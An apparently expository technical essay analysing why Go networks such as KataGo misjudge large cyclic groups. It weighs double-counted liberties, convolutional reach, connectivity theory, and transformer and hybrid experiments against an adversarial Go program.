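A method that counts liberties correctly around a loop is easy to write. It marks one stone of the chain, then repeatedly marks every stone of the same colour next to a marked one until it finds no new stones. Finally, it marks each empty point next to the chain and counts those points. On the ring of 20 stones, the marking spreads both ways from the first stone and stops when the two sides meet, and the method counts 6 liberties. Visiting a point twice doesn't change the count because the point is already marked, whereas a method that adds up liberties would count the same one twice.

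The final count is hard for a network that passes messages locally. The total number of marks around the chain has to reach every stone, and if the network passes it along as a sum, it can again count the same liberty more than once around a loop. Sending a separate signal for each possible liberty would let the network identify a second copy as a repeat. But a 19 by 19 board has 361 points, and the 20-block KataGo network stores only 256 numbers at each point for everything it computes, too few to give every point its own signal.

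Double counting can be avoided with less computation, at least for eyes. Suppose each eye on the board has its own number, and each stone passes on only the highest and lowest eye numbers that have reached it. If these differ, the group has at least two eyes. A second lap around a loop can't change the highest or lowest number, so the rule is as reliable on a ring as on a line. Convolutional layers can compute this kind of comparison. The remaining difficulty is that an eye of several points needs a single number, but a few layers could assign one locally. Such a network could therefore probably compute a correct rule for eyes, and the hypothesis has to explain why training doesn't produce one.

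Wu argues that a correct rule would be harder to learn and use more of the network's capacity, but would win few extra games. The correct rule and the simple sum give the same answer for every group without a large loop, so training on those groups doesn't favour either rule. They differ only on large loops, which rarely decide a game. Capacity used for loops is also unavailable for the fights and openings that occur in every game.

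The simple rule is also easier to learn in small steps. Training improves a network by making many slight adjustments to its weights, each of which has to reduce the error on recent games. A layer that moves liberty counts one stone further immediately helps the network judge slightly longer groups, while a layer that starts numbering eyes is useless until later layers compare the numbers. Wu points out that each layer has to learn its own step, because the layers do not share weights. He expects the network to learn the wrong rule first and then get stuck with it.

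If he is right, the counting rule is a *shortcut*, a rule that matches the correct one on almost all the training data but differs from it elsewhere. This could explain why programs trained by different people make the same error, but so could their shared training method.

The networks' computation is probably less tidy than the formula. Leela Zero's users have found positions in which it fails to detect that a large group has one liberty left. Wu takes this as a sign that the networks learn many partial rules that together almost always work, rather than a general method of counting. If so, the sum around the ring would be a simplified description of what these rules have in common.

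### Small loops in ordinary groups

Taken literally, the rule would fail in nearly every game of Go, because solid groups contain many small loops. Even a two-by-two square of stones is a loop. On an open part of the board it has eight liberties, two next to each stone. In 40 rounds the messages go round it ten times in each direction, so each stone's total would be 80 + 80 + 2 = 162. The totals grow even faster in larger blocks, where stones with three or four neighbours pass on several copies of the same liberties. A network that overcounted the liberties of ordinary blocks twentyfold could not play at a professional level.

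Wu replies that small loops are a different problem because a few layers can cover a small shape whole, so the network can learn what a two-by-two block looks like without passing information around it. Small loops are also common enough that errors would hurt the network's play, and it needs to recognise some of them anyway to tell whether a group has two eyes.

The reply is plausible, but it changes the hypothesis. The network would now have two methods, an accurate one for nearby stones and a sum for everything further away, and the error would occur only in loops too large for the accurate one. Wu doesn't give the distance at which the network would switch methods. Until someone finds it by experiment, the hypothesis is consistent with either a correct or an incorrect judgment of a loop of almost any size.

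A sudden change in the error at the same loop size in many different positions would be better evidence for two separate methods than a gradual increase as loops get larger. A gradual increase might mean that the accurate method becomes less effective with distance, but it could also reflect how rarely larger loops occur.

### What the account predicts

Opening the loop should remove the error. If a white stone replaces one stone of the black ring, the ring becomes a line, and the total should drop from 24 or more to the true count. Replacing any stone in the ring should have this effect, as long as the liberties and the surrounding fight stay the same. Wu's edited positions agree with this, since the misjudgement disappeared when he broke the loop. But they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because he already knew that loops were the problem when he proposed the rule. A loop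 around the owner's own territory, with no enemy stones inside, would be a more independent test. The rule should overcount there too, though the error would show only if the group was really in danger.

One might also expect the error to grow with the size of the loop, but the formula supports this only up to a point. After T rounds, a stone's total contains its own liberties and those of T stones on each side, counting repeats. If the ring has n stones and L liberties, the average total is therefore L × (1 + 2T) / n. For rings with 6 liberties, this gives:

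| Stones in the ring | Average total after 40 rounds | Average total after 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.3 | 48.3 |
| 40 | 12.2 | 24.2 |
| 60 | 8.1 | 16.1 |

Messages complete fewer laps around a larger ring, so the overcount is smaller. Larger rings usually have more liberties, but this doesn't reverse the trend. If a ring of 40 stones has 12 liberties, the average total after 40 rounds is again 24.3, which is about twice the true count instead of four times. The literal rule therefore predicts that the error appears once a ring is too large for the accurate local method, then shrinks as rings get larger. It also predicts more overcounting in deeper networks, unless they have learned to weaken the messages.

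If the network miscounts eyes, the size of the ring should matter less, because two apparent eyes are enough at any size as long as the count has time to travel all the way around. With 40 rounds, every stone in a ring of up to 41 stones receives information about the eye from both sides. In longer rings, the stones nearest the eye receive it from only one side.

Another test could distinguish miscounted eyes from miscounted liberties. It would use a loop with a fixed number of liberties, surrounded by living groups, and vary only the loop's eyes. If the network miscounts eyes, it should rate a loop with one eye as safe, and a loop with no eyes and no room for any as much less safe. If it miscounts liberties, the eye should matter less. The test can't use a loop with two real eyes, because the network would be right to call it alive.

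The prediction that would be easiest to refute is that the networks always overrate a loop's safety. Double counting can only add, so once the messages have covered the ring, the total can't be below the true count, and the networks should never judge a safe loop to be dead. The evidence is not entirely clear. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a player reported that KataGo had also made what he called the opposite mistake, leaving alone a large circular group of the adversary's that it could have killed.

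That case might not be an exception. The counting rule applies to both colours, so it should make KataGo overrate the opponent's loops as well as its own, and a program that rates a group as safe won't try to capture it. But another contributor replied that errors about cyclic groups can go in either direction, and compared them to ladders. A program that hasn't learned to read ladders sometimes starts one that fails and sometimes runs from one that works. On this view, the network hasn't learned the concept of a cyclic group, and no specific rule pushes its estimate upwards. Testing the networks on cyclic groups that are safe, but not obviously so, would help decide between these explanations. If the networks often rated such groups as lost, double counting could not be the whole explanation.

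In a later discussion, Wu himself gave more weight to how much cyclic fights vary. The loop can have a large eye, a small one or none, its connections can be solid or loose, and the group inside can be dead, alive or undecided. He thinks that too little of what a network learns from ordinary fights carries over to these cases, which leaves many separate flaws, and that any one adversary finds only one or two of them. This is compatible with a faulty count, but it changes what to expect from training. A network that learns to correct a single faulty count in one kind of cyclic fight should improve at the others too, whereas a network with separate flaws may have to learn each kind from its own examples.

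## The case that convolution is the cause

Wu's counting rule suits convolutional networks, and the first programs shown to misjudge large loops were all convolutional. But those programs were also all trained by self-play, which could equally explain the error, so the size of the loops is better evidence that convolution is the cause than the architecture the programs share.

A convolutional layer computes a new value y for each point of the board from the old values x at that point and its eight neighbours. For the point in row r and column c:

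y(r, c) = f(b + the sum of w(i, j) · x(r + i, c + j) over i, j = −1, 0, 1)

The nine weights w and the constant b come from training, and f is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. KataGo's 40-block network keeps 256 values at each point instead of one, so it has many more weights, but they are still the same at every point. The network can therefore learn a shape in one corner and recognise it in the others. This is a great advantage in Go, where most shapes can appear anywhere.

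The ring of stones around a one-point eye fits inside a 3×3 square, so a single layer can cover it. A ring five points wide takes two layers, and one 13 points wide takes six. The larger the ring, the more the network has to assemble it from pieces, most of which look the same whether or not the ring closes. Such a network might well handle small loops correctly and fail on large ones, as the Go programs do.

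### The forum exchange

A commenter on the post by Gleave and colleagues asked whether convolution caused the weakness, since all the vulnerable programs seemed to use it. To the commenter, Wu's training on cyclic positions sounded like an attempt to train away a flaw in the architecture. Such training might remove one version of the exploit only for another to appear.

Adam Gleave replied that the team thought there might be a connection. He said they had tried networks with larger *kernels* (the grid of weights, 3×3 in the formula above) and the problem had not improved, which was weak evidence against a connection. They were also considering training a transformer from scratch, and planned to look inside the network for the source of the error.

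The commenter had not expected larger kernels to fix the problem, except perhaps by making the necessary loops bigger or harder to find. The commenter suggested that another setting might be responsible, such as the stride, which is how far the kernel moves between outputs. Stride had caused checkerboard patterns in some image generators, and larger kernels had not removed them. This suggestion fits KataGo poorly, because the layers that Wu describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* keep values for every point of the board, so the kernel doesn't skip any.

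The balloon comparison is also weaker evidence for convolution than it may seem, because a network that learned each kind of loop separately would behave the same way whatever its architecture. Convolution even makes it less likely that the weakness would move to another part of the board. The weights are the same everywhere, so a defence learned in one corner should mostly work in the others, and the weakness would have to move to a different kind of loop.

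People who blame convolution may mean one of three things. The network may be unable to combine information from the whole of a large loop. It may be able to do that but have too few layers to follow the stones around the loop. Or it may have enough layers but learn a wrong, more local rule because convolution makes that rule easier to learn. More layers would help with the first two problems but might not fix the third.

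### Whether the network can see the whole loop

Each 3×3 convolution lets a point's value depend on points one step further away in every direction, including diagonally. After n convolutions, the point's *receptive field*, the part of the board that can influence its value, is a square 2n + 1 points wide, cut off at the board's edges. Opposite edges and opposite corners of a 19×19 board are both 18 steps apart, so 18 convolutions let every point depend on every other, and nine are enough for the centre point to depend on the whole board.

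KataGo's documentation describes two convolutions in each block, so the 40-block network has 80, enough to carry information across the board four times. Every point can draw on the whole board by the end of the ninth block, after 18 convolutions. KataGo's newer 18-block networks use a different block. The open-source shogi library miniosl reimplements this block with four 3×3 convolutions, which gives 72 in total, still far more than the 18 needed.

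KataGo also has a faster way to send information across the board, called *global pooling*. At a few places in the network, a pooling layer computes three figures for each of a set of values: its average over the board, that average scaled by the board's width, and its maximum. The network then uses these figures to adjust the values at every point. Wu added pooling because information from the whole board would be hard or impossible to use with convolution alone, and he found that it greatly improved the later stages of training.

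However, pooling discards locations. An average over the board can encode how many eyes Black has, but not whether two of them belong to the same group. The network can pool more specific features, but to compute them it must first relate the stones to each other.

Shallow networks do run into the limit on how far convolutions carry information. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a fast network with only six blocks. It warns that this network has too few layers to perceive the whole board at once and may be unusually weak, for its general strength, in positions with very large groups or capturing races, where Go networks are already weak. With two convolutions per block, the network would have 12, so a point on the left edge would receive information from only 13 of the 19 columns, apart from anything that arrived through pooling.

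Being able to see a distant point doesn't guarantee that it has much influence. Suppose all the weights are equal and f changes nothing. The influence of a point then depends on the number of routes from it through the layers, and there are many more routes from nearby points. After n convolutions, the influence of a point d columns away, compared with one in the same column, is roughly:

e^(−3d² / 4n)

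For d = 18, this is about 0.05 after 80 convolutions and 0.002 after 40. KataGo is a *residual* network, in which each block adds its result to the values it received, so many routes skip blocks and the influence would fall off faster. Training can strengthen the distant connections, and pooling bypasses them. The calculation only shows why a network might start out relying on nearby points. Information from the far side of a loop can still affect the output, so a complete lack of that information can't explain KataGo's error.

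### Following a chain that winds

To judge a group, the network must identify which stones belong to it. One way is to pass information along the stones and stop where the chain stops, as Wu's rule does. The number of layers needed then depends on the length of the route through the chain, which can be much greater than the distance across the board.

A square loop k points wide has 4(k − 1) stones. Its opposite corners are k − 1 steps apart if diagonal moves are allowed, but 2(k − 1) steps apart along the stones. A loop around the edge of a 19 by 19 board has 72 stones, and its opposite corners are 18 steps apart diagonally and 36 along the stones.

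A chain that doubles back is harder to trace. Suppose Black fills every other row of the board, starting at the top, and joins each row to the next with one stone, alternately at the right edge and the left. The chain has 199 stones, and its two ends are 198 steps apart. Convolutions can cut the corners diagonally, which saves 18 steps, but the remaining 180 are more than twice as many as the 40-block network can trace. In a network limited to 3×3 convolutions, both ends of this chain could fall within the receptive field after 18 layers, yet the network would still have too few layers to trace the connection.

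No sensible game produces such a chain, and the loops that defeat KataGo are much easier to trace. A 9 by 9 square loop has 32 stones, so information from the opposite side arrives after 16 layers. Even a ragged loop with twice as many stones would take 32 layers. That leaves 48, which should be plenty for finding eyes and liberties before passing them on and for comparing the group with its neighbours afterwards. KataGo also loses to the adversary on 12 by 12 boards, where the largest possible square loop has only 44 stones.

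The weakness also appears in networks of very different depths. The small convolutional control in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* has 10 blocks and therefore 20 convolutions. A 60-block KataGo network, which has 120 convolutions, had trained on some cyclic positions but still lost many games to an adversary fine-tuned against it. These networks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. A better test would train networks in the same way, vary only the number of layers, and measure the largest loop that each network judges correctly. If a lack of layers is the cause, the size of that loop should grow steadily with depth.

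The adversary gives another reason to doubt that KataGo has too few layers. Its network has only six blocks, yet it learned to surround and capture large loops, and its estimates in those games are less overconfident than KataGo's. It may lack a general method for judging loops and rely instead on regularities in KataGo's play and on its access to KataGo's network. Still, a convolutional network much shallower than KataGo's can evidently learn something useful about these positions when they decide most of its games.

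### Why connectedness is hard to learn

Neural network theorists have long studied the difficulty of deciding what is connected to what. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved one of the best-known results in *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied networks with many detectors that each look at part of a picture. The network makes its decision by comparing a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs with a threshold. If each detector sees only a small area, no choice of weights lets the network correctly decide for every picture whether a figure is connected.

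A version of their argument fits on a Go board:

```
Ring and bar          Snake

X X X X X X X         X X X X X X X
X . . . . . X         X . . . . . .
X X X X X X X         X X X X X X X
. . . . . . .         . . . . . . X
X X X X X X X         X X X X X X X
```

Each position has three rows of stones, with one link at the left end and one at the right. When both links are in the same gap between rows, they join two rows into a closed ring and leave the third separate. When they are in different gaps, all the stones form one snake. Turning each of these upside down gives another of the same kind, so there are four positions, two with rings and two with snakes.

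Suppose no detector is wide enough to see both ends. Each link then contributes its own amount to the sum, whatever happens at the other end. Call these amounts L₁ and L₂ for a left link in the upper or lower gap, and R₁ and R₂ for a right link. Everything else in the sum is the same in all four positions and can be absorbed into the threshold T. To recognise the rings, the network needs:

L₁ + R₁ > T and L₂ + R₂ > T

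To reject the snakes, it needs:

L₁ + R₂ ≤ T and L₂ + R₁ ≤ T

Adding the first pair of conditions gives L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂ > 2T. Adding the second pair gives L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂ ≤ 2T, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions. The network therefore can't distinguish a closed ring from an open snake, and for the same reason it can't distinguish two chains from one.

Minsky and Papert also found that local detectors can compute the number of connected pieces minus the number of holes. In Go, this equals the number of stones, minus the number of touching pairs, plus the number of solid two-by-two blocks. Both positions above have 23 stones, 22 touching pairs and no blocks, so the total is 1 for each. The ring position has two chains and one hole, and the snake has one chain and no hole. KataGo's pooling layers could supply this kind of total, but it wouldn't distinguish the two positions.

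The proof holds on a fixed 19 by 19 board as long as the detectors are narrower than the figure, but it applies only when the decision comes from one weighted sum. In KataGo, later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, and after enough layers a single value can depend on both links. Minsky and Papert's result explains why a network needs depth for this problem, but it doesn't show that 80 convolutions are too few.

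Experiments on images suggest that deep networks can have trouble learning to relate distant points even when their receptive fields are large enough. In *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (2018), Drew Linsley and colleagues trained networks to tell whether two dots in a picture lay on the same dashed curve. Ordinary convolutional networks had more trouble as the curves became longer. A single recurrent layer, which applies the same weights repeatedly, matched or beat all of them with far fewer weights.

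That recurrent layer also uses convolution, but it can learn one step along a curve and repeat it. An ordinary deep network has to learn the step separately in every layer, as Wu pointed out about KataGo. The difficulty is therefore more likely to come from the separate layers than from convolution. The comparison with Go is loose, though, because a Go board has far fewer points than these pictures, and KataGo receives the exact position of every stone and trained on millions of games. The task also used open curves, so it tested whether a network can follow a line, not whether it counts correctly around a loop.

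### Reach and shortcuts in transformers

If convolution's short steps are the problem, attention should help, because it lets distant points exchange information directly. Theorists have studied this question using graphs, which are sets of nodes, some joined by edges. A Go chain is a graph whose nodes are stones and whose edges join touching stones. The task is to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them.

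Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, worked out the maximum distance over which a simplified transformer can detect that two nodes in a graph are connected. Its input is a table A with a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge, and for each node paired with itself. The power Aᵏ counts the k-step walks between each pair of nodes, where a step may stay in place, so an entry is above zero exactly when the two nodes are at most k steps apart. Each attention layer can combine three copies of the previous layer's output, which triples the distance covered. With L layers, the transformer can correctly connect every pair up to 3ᴸ steps apart. If its weights are never negative, it will always fail on some graph containing two nodes 3ᴸ + 1 steps apart.

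Convolution adds one step per layer, so the gap widens quickly:

| Route along the stones | Steps | Convolutions | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway round a 9 by 9 square loop | 16 | 16 | 3 |
| Halfway round the edge of the board | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| From end to end of the 199-stone chain | 198 | 198 | 5 |

These figures don't account for the diagonal shortcuts at corners. The attention figures also assume that the network already has information about which stones touch. A Go transformer would have to compute this from the position.

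Greater reach did not ensure that the transformers learned the right method. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes, where each pair had an 8% chance of being joined. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains. The longest distance within each chain is 9, which two layers can theoretically reach (3² = 9). Adding layers and searching extensively for better training settings did not fix the failure.

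The transformers relied on a shortcut that treats two nodes as connected if both have many edges. This usually gives the right answer in a random graph. Ye and colleagues trace the shortcut to training examples that the network can't solve by following edges, which teach it this cruder method instead. When the team trained only on graphs the network could solve by following edges, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact method.

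That cause probably doesn't apply to KataGo, since hardly any chain in a real game is too long for 80 convolutions. The rarity of large loops more plausibly explains why it would keep a shortcut. But the experiment shows that a network without convolution can score almost perfectly on ordinary examples, have the capacity for the correct method, and still learn a different one. The claim that Go networks learned a bad rule because it was easier therefore doesn't depend on convolution. Convolution could still influence which rule they learned. The transformers' shortcut relied on the number of edges at each node, while a network that works by short local steps might be more likely to learn to pass counts along a chain.

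These results on connectivity don't rule out Wu's counting rule either. Walks around a loop increase the numbers in Aᵏ. That doesn't affect a connectivity test, which only checks whether a number is above zero, but it would make a liberty count wrong.

Much of the theory concerns graphs that grow without limit, which need a growing number of layers. A Go board has a fixed size and a finite number of positions, so in principle a sufficiently large network could judge every one of them correctly. The theorems support the claim that the correct method takes many coordinated steps and that training may find a simpler one first, but they can't show that KataGo's architecture makes the error unavoidable.

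### The trial with larger kernels

The FAR AI team's trial with larger kernels bears more directly on Go. A kernel k points wide extends a network's reach by (k − 1)/2 points per layer, so a network with 7×7 kernels could cross the board in six layers instead of 18. The team found that larger kernels did not improve how the network judged loops, which suggests that short reach is not the whole problem.

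Gleave himself was not sure that larger kernels would work. They reduce the network's need to rely on nearby points, but it might still tend to do so. Larger kernels might also extend the network's reach more than they improve its ability to trace a chain. Each new value in a convolutional layer still comes from one weighted sum over the kernel's window, which can't in general determine which stones in the window are connected. The network might need several layers to work that out, however large the kernel.

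Gleave said a more serious problem with the trial was that the team had trained these networks on KataGo's old self-play games instead of letting them generate their own. If neither side attacked large loops in those games, as the self-play account suggests, the recorded results would make such loops look safe. Any network that learned to predict those results accurately would probably learn the same misjudgement, with or without convolution.

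If the larger kernels had cured the error despite the old games, that would have been strong evidence that convolution's short reach was to blame. Their failure is much weaker evidence against that explanation, because the old games could have caused it. Gleave also gave no kernel sizes or error rates in his reply, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. He expected a clearer answer from a transformer trained on its own games, but when the team later built one, it still lost to the cyclic attack.

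## Tests that replace convolution with attention

A network without convolution that learns from its own games is a better test than the larger-kernel trial, whose networks learned from KataGo's old games. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues kept most of KataGo but replaced the convolutional part of its network with a *vision transformer*, an image-recognition design in which every part of the picture can use information from every other part directly. According to FAR AI's summary of the work, *Beyond the Board*, they did this because convolution processes nearby points together and so may handle large cyclic patterns poorly. If convolution were the only cause, a transformer trained in the same way should judge large loops correctly.

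### How attention crosses the board

The transformer divides the board into two-by-two patches of points. A 19-by-19 board doesn't divide evenly, so the program adds an empty row and column, which gives 100 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Each of its 16 layers then updates all 100 lists.

To do this, a layer computes three shorter lists from each patch i, called the query q(i), the key k(i) and the value v(i). The match between one patch's query and another's key sets how much the second contributes to the first:

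a(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / the sum of exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d) over all patches m

new information for patch i = the sum of a(i, j) · v(j) over all patches j

Here d is the length of a query, 64 in this network. Each layer does the calculation six times in parallel with different weights and combines the results. The distance between two patches doesn't appear in the formula, so a patch can draw as much on the opposite corner of the board as on the patch beside it.

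A square loop nine points wide touches 16 patches. Attention can pass information between any two of them in one layer, whereas convolution could need 16 layers. But attention doesn't by itself identify which patches belong to the same group, so the transformer still has to compute that.

The step that turns patches into lists is technically also a convolution, with windows that don't overlap. But it only combines points within one patch, so it can't be what stops the network from relating the two sides of a large loop.

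### Training and strength

Other researchers had already trained transformers to play Go, but on games played by humans or convolutional networks. This transformer learned only from games that transformers played against themselves. The team also trained a small convolutional network as a control.

| Network | Depth | Parameters | Training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16 layers | 29.2 million | 563 |
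| Convolutional control | 10 blocks | 3.0 million | 121 |
| KataGo network of 2022 | 40 blocks | 46.6 million | 21,681 |

A GPU-day is a day's work for one V100 graphics processor. The transformer's total includes the four-layer and eight-layer versions that came before it.

The transformer had about a fortieth as much training as KataGo's 2022 network, and it gained less strength from that training than a convolutional network would have. The convolutional control, with a fifth as many parameters, ended up about as strong as the eight-layer transformer. The transformer's weakness matters because a weak program could lose large groups for many reasons unrelated to loops.

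The team measured the transformer's strength in Elo points. A player rated D points above an opponent should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game. They estimated that the transformer at 32,768 visits was 1,125 points stronger than KataGo's 2022 network at one visit. Wang and colleagues had rated that network at 2,738 on a scale for professionals, which puts the transformer at 3,863. The highest rating any human had reached by May 2024 was 3,877. At 65,536 visits, the transformer's estimated rating rises to 3,974.

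These figures add one estimate to another, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but games against professionals support the general level. The team's web page, *Vision transformer*, describes three of these games, all played at 65,536 visits. The transformer beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, then beat him by 4 points in a rematch. Li gained his advantage in the first game with the Flying Dagger, the opening that KataGo had trained on from prepared positions and the transformer had not. He agreed to avoid it in the rematch.

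### The original attack, without retraining

The adversary that beat KataGo had never played against a transformer. Without further training, it won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits, not far below its win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

A 2.5% win rate is high for a player this weak. By the Elo formula, it corresponds to a rating about 640 points below the opponent's. The adversary plays ordinary Go like a novice, and the gap between a novice and a strong professional is much larger than that, so it should hardly ever win. The scores also suggest that it wins in only one way. In the four wins that *Vision transformer* shows, its margin was between 86.5 and 130.5 points, which is hard to reach without capturing a very large group. In the four losses, it lost by 261.5 to 337.5 points, or most of the board.

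These wins also suggest that transformers and convolutional networks make much the same mistake. The original adversary learned its strategy entirely against convolutional networks, and the transformer learned nothing from a convolutional network's games, yet the strategy works at all against it. Wins by an adversary trained against a transformer would be weaker evidence, because it might have found a weakness peculiar to transformers that merely happened to involve loops.

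The adversary's low win rate does not measure how often the transformer misjudges a loop. The adversary must first get its opponent to surround the bait and complete the loop, and it learned to do this against KataGo's style of play. A program that plays differently might rarely complete the loop, and so lose few games even if it judges loops no better. The low win rate is therefore poor evidence that the transformer is safer than KataGo.

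### An adversary trained on the transformer

The team then fine-tuned the adversary against the transformer. They started the transformer at one visit per move and kept doubling its visits as the adversary improved, up to 2,048. The fine-tuned adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits per move, 32 times the training maximum.

Fine-tuning the adversary took 409 GPU-days, 73% as many as training the transformer itself. By the same team's count, training the original adversary took only about a tenth as much compute as training KataGo. The higher ratio probably reflects how briefly the transformer had trained more than how hard transformers are to attack.

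The new adversary tends to put a small group inside the loop and fill most of the board with stones. In one game, its inside group was in place in the centre by move 49. The transformer closed the loop around that group on move 248 and captured the group on move 255, which would normally have saved the loop. But the adversary then built a second group in the emptied space. The transformer failed to recognise that its loop was in danger again, and by move 283 the loop could not be saved.

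Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with his own cyclic attack. He gave the groups around the loop plenty of liberties so that the transformer would have to detect the danger early to avoid losing. It didn't, and it resigned after 244 moves. His win makes it less likely that the attack depends on a quirk only a trained adversary could find.

### The convolutional control

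The transformer differed from KataGo in training as well as architecture. Its training was much shorter, used only one set of rules and left out the prepared positions. Any of these differences might have made the transformer more vulnerable. The control network had the same kind of training but used convolution, so it shows what the training produces without attention.

The control was also highly vulnerable to the adversary that had trained against the transformer. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that the adversary isn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. They are probably right, but this adversary began as a copy of the one that beat KataGo, so it may have kept some of its skill against convolutional networks. A test with an adversary trained only against transformers would provide better evidence.

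They also compared saved versions of the two networks at similar playing strengths. The control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower strength than the transformer did, and they suggest that transformers may be marginally more robust at a given strength. But the original adversary had learned to beat convolutional networks, so it would probably do better against the control even if both networks judged loops equally badly. Comparing the two networks' value estimates on the same positions would avoid this bias here too.

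### Whether 16 layers are enough

A critic could reply that the transformer was too shallow. One layer can carry information across the board, but the network also has to identify the group, find its eyes and liberties, and compare it with its neighbours. Each step may depend on the one before, and 16 layers might not be enough.

Tseng and colleagues use results from smaller boards to argue that the transformer's weakness doesn't come from lacking the depth to analyse a whole 19 by 19 board. If it did, the transformer should cope better on small boards, and better there than a convolutional network does. But its adversary still beat it at 512 visits on boards as small as 13 by 13. This is little different from KataGo's 2022 convolutional network, which lost to the original adversary on boards down to 12 by 12. The team also built an 11 by 11 position by hand, containing a loop that the transformer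 misjudged at 512 visits.

The smallest board on which an adversary wins depends partly on how the adversary was trained. The one fine-tuned against the transformer played over half of its fine-tuning games on the full board and only about 3% on 12 by 12, so it had little practice building loops in a small space. The hand-built position avoids this problem because no adversary has to create it during a game. The transformer misjudges that position even though the adversary doesn't win on a board of that size, but a single position can't show how common such errors are.

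The geometry also weakens the simplest form of the objection. On an 11 by 11 board, the largest square loop that leaves room for a full ring of enemy stones around it is nine points wide. It touches 16 patches, so opposite sides are eight patches apart along the loop. On a 13 by 13 board, the largest such loop is 11 points wide and touches 20 patches, so opposite sides are ten apart. Even if each attention layer moved information by only one patch, 16 layers would be more than enough to carry it halfway round either loop. Real loops are more irregular, but attention can also move information much further than one patch per layer.

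So the transformer can almost certainly pass information from one side of these loops to the other. More layers might still help it learn a correct rule. The team conclude only that a modest increase in depth would be unlikely to fix the problem, and leave open whether a much deeper transformer would solve it.

The weakness survived the growth from four layers to eight and then to 16, but this may not be a clean test of depth, because the 16-layer network spent 532 million of its 650 million training steps (82%) learning from the smaller networks' games. It could have picked up a misjudgement from those games that began with a lack of depth. The larger-kernel trial has a more serious version of the same flaw. The 16-layer network trained on its own games for the last 118 million steps, but it gained only about 18 Elo points in that time, so it may not have changed much. A deep transformer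 that generated all its own training games would be a better test.

### What the transformer had in common with KataGo

The new network kept KataGo's inputs (including the liberty marks), output layers and self-play training. The experiment therefore changed the middle of the network but left the other possible causes of the misjudgment in place.

Wu described his counting rule as one that convolution makes easy to learn, but attention could carry out the same sum in fewer layers. In the earlier ring of 20 stones with 6 liberties, each stone starts with only the liberties assigned to it. Suppose that in each layer, every stone adds to its own total the totals of two other stones, one further along the chain in each direction, chosen so that the three stretches they cover lie end to end. The number of stones covered on each side then grows from 0 to 1, 4, 13 and 40. After four layers, the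 average total is 6 × 81 / 20 = 24.3, the same overcount that message passing between neighbours produced in 40 rounds.

That calculation shows only what attention can compute. Finding the right stone further along a winding chain is itself difficult, and this transformer may have learned to do something quite different.

Attention also makes a correct method possible. Each patch appears only once in the sum over j, so if a patch's query matched exactly the patches of its own group, one layer could collect information from the whole group without counting anything twice. The network would need to determine which patches are connected, and Ye and colleagues' transformers learned a shortcut on that task. A patch may also contain stones from two groups, which the network would have to keep apart.

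The experiment shows that the error can arise without convolution, and the web page *Vision transformer* concludes that this rules out convolution as the root cause of the vulnerability. Convolution could still contribute to KataGo's error, though. It might make the misjudgement more severe, or harder to correct with extra training. Two networks could even make the same error for different reasons, although the original adversary's success against the transformer makes this less likely.

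To find out how much convolution contributes, one would train different architectures on the same games and compare the size of their errors.

### A hybrid trained on human games

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) compares ResTNet, a design that mixes convolutional and attention blocks, with a network that uses only convolution. For 19 by 19 Go, each network had ten blocks. ResTNet had seven convolutional blocks and three attention blocks, spaced through the network, and its attention worked on single points instead of two-by-two patches.

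To save computing power, they trained both on a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server. Neither network learned from self-play.

The tests used 24 published games in which Wang and colleagues' adversary had captured a loop from KataGo. Each network had an extra output added to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the true owner. Full confidence in the wrong player gives an error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favours neither player, gives an error of 1.

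The convolutional network's average error was 2.58, far worse than if it had always predicted 0. In 11 of the 24 games its error was above 3.6, meaning it predicted the wrong owner with near certainty. The hybrid did better than the convolutional network in 20 of the games, often by a wide margin, but its average error of 1.07 was still no better than always predicting 0. Its error ranged from near zero in a few games to 3.19 in the worst.

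Ju and colleagues also had both networks play against the adversary from 24 openings taken from these games. Each opening already contained a circular pattern, and the network had to find the moves to save its stones. They played 30 games from each, and the adversary's attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid. The hybrid did better from every opening, though it still lost half its games from its worst one. These rates aren't comparable with the 2.5% for Tseng and colleagues' transformer, because in those games the adversary started from an empty board and had to build the circular pattern first.

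The ownership test used positions from late in the game, when the loop's fate was already settled. The convolutional network predicted the owner almost perfectly in three of the games, yet it lost between 67% and 93% of its games from the openings with the same numbers. It could apparently identify these loops as dead but not detect the danger early enough to save them.

The hybrid is a slightly stronger player in general, but that can't account for much of the improvement. It won 60.9% of its games against four early KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network, a difference of about 50 Elo points. Cutting the adversary's success rate from 70% to 24% is equivalent to about 350 Elo points. The hybrid was also better at predicting whether a ladder works. When the team trained a small extra output on each network for this task, its accuracy was 80.01% for the hybrid and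 59.15% for the convolutional network. Attention seems to help with patterns that stretch across the board, including loops.

Attention might help KataGo less than it helped the convolutional network in this comparison. That network has 20 convolutions, barely enough to carry information across the board once, and its blocks follow AlphaZero's design, without KataGo's global pooling. KataGo's much deeper network may already have some of what attention added. The comparison also included only one network of each kind, so chance in training could explain part of the difference.

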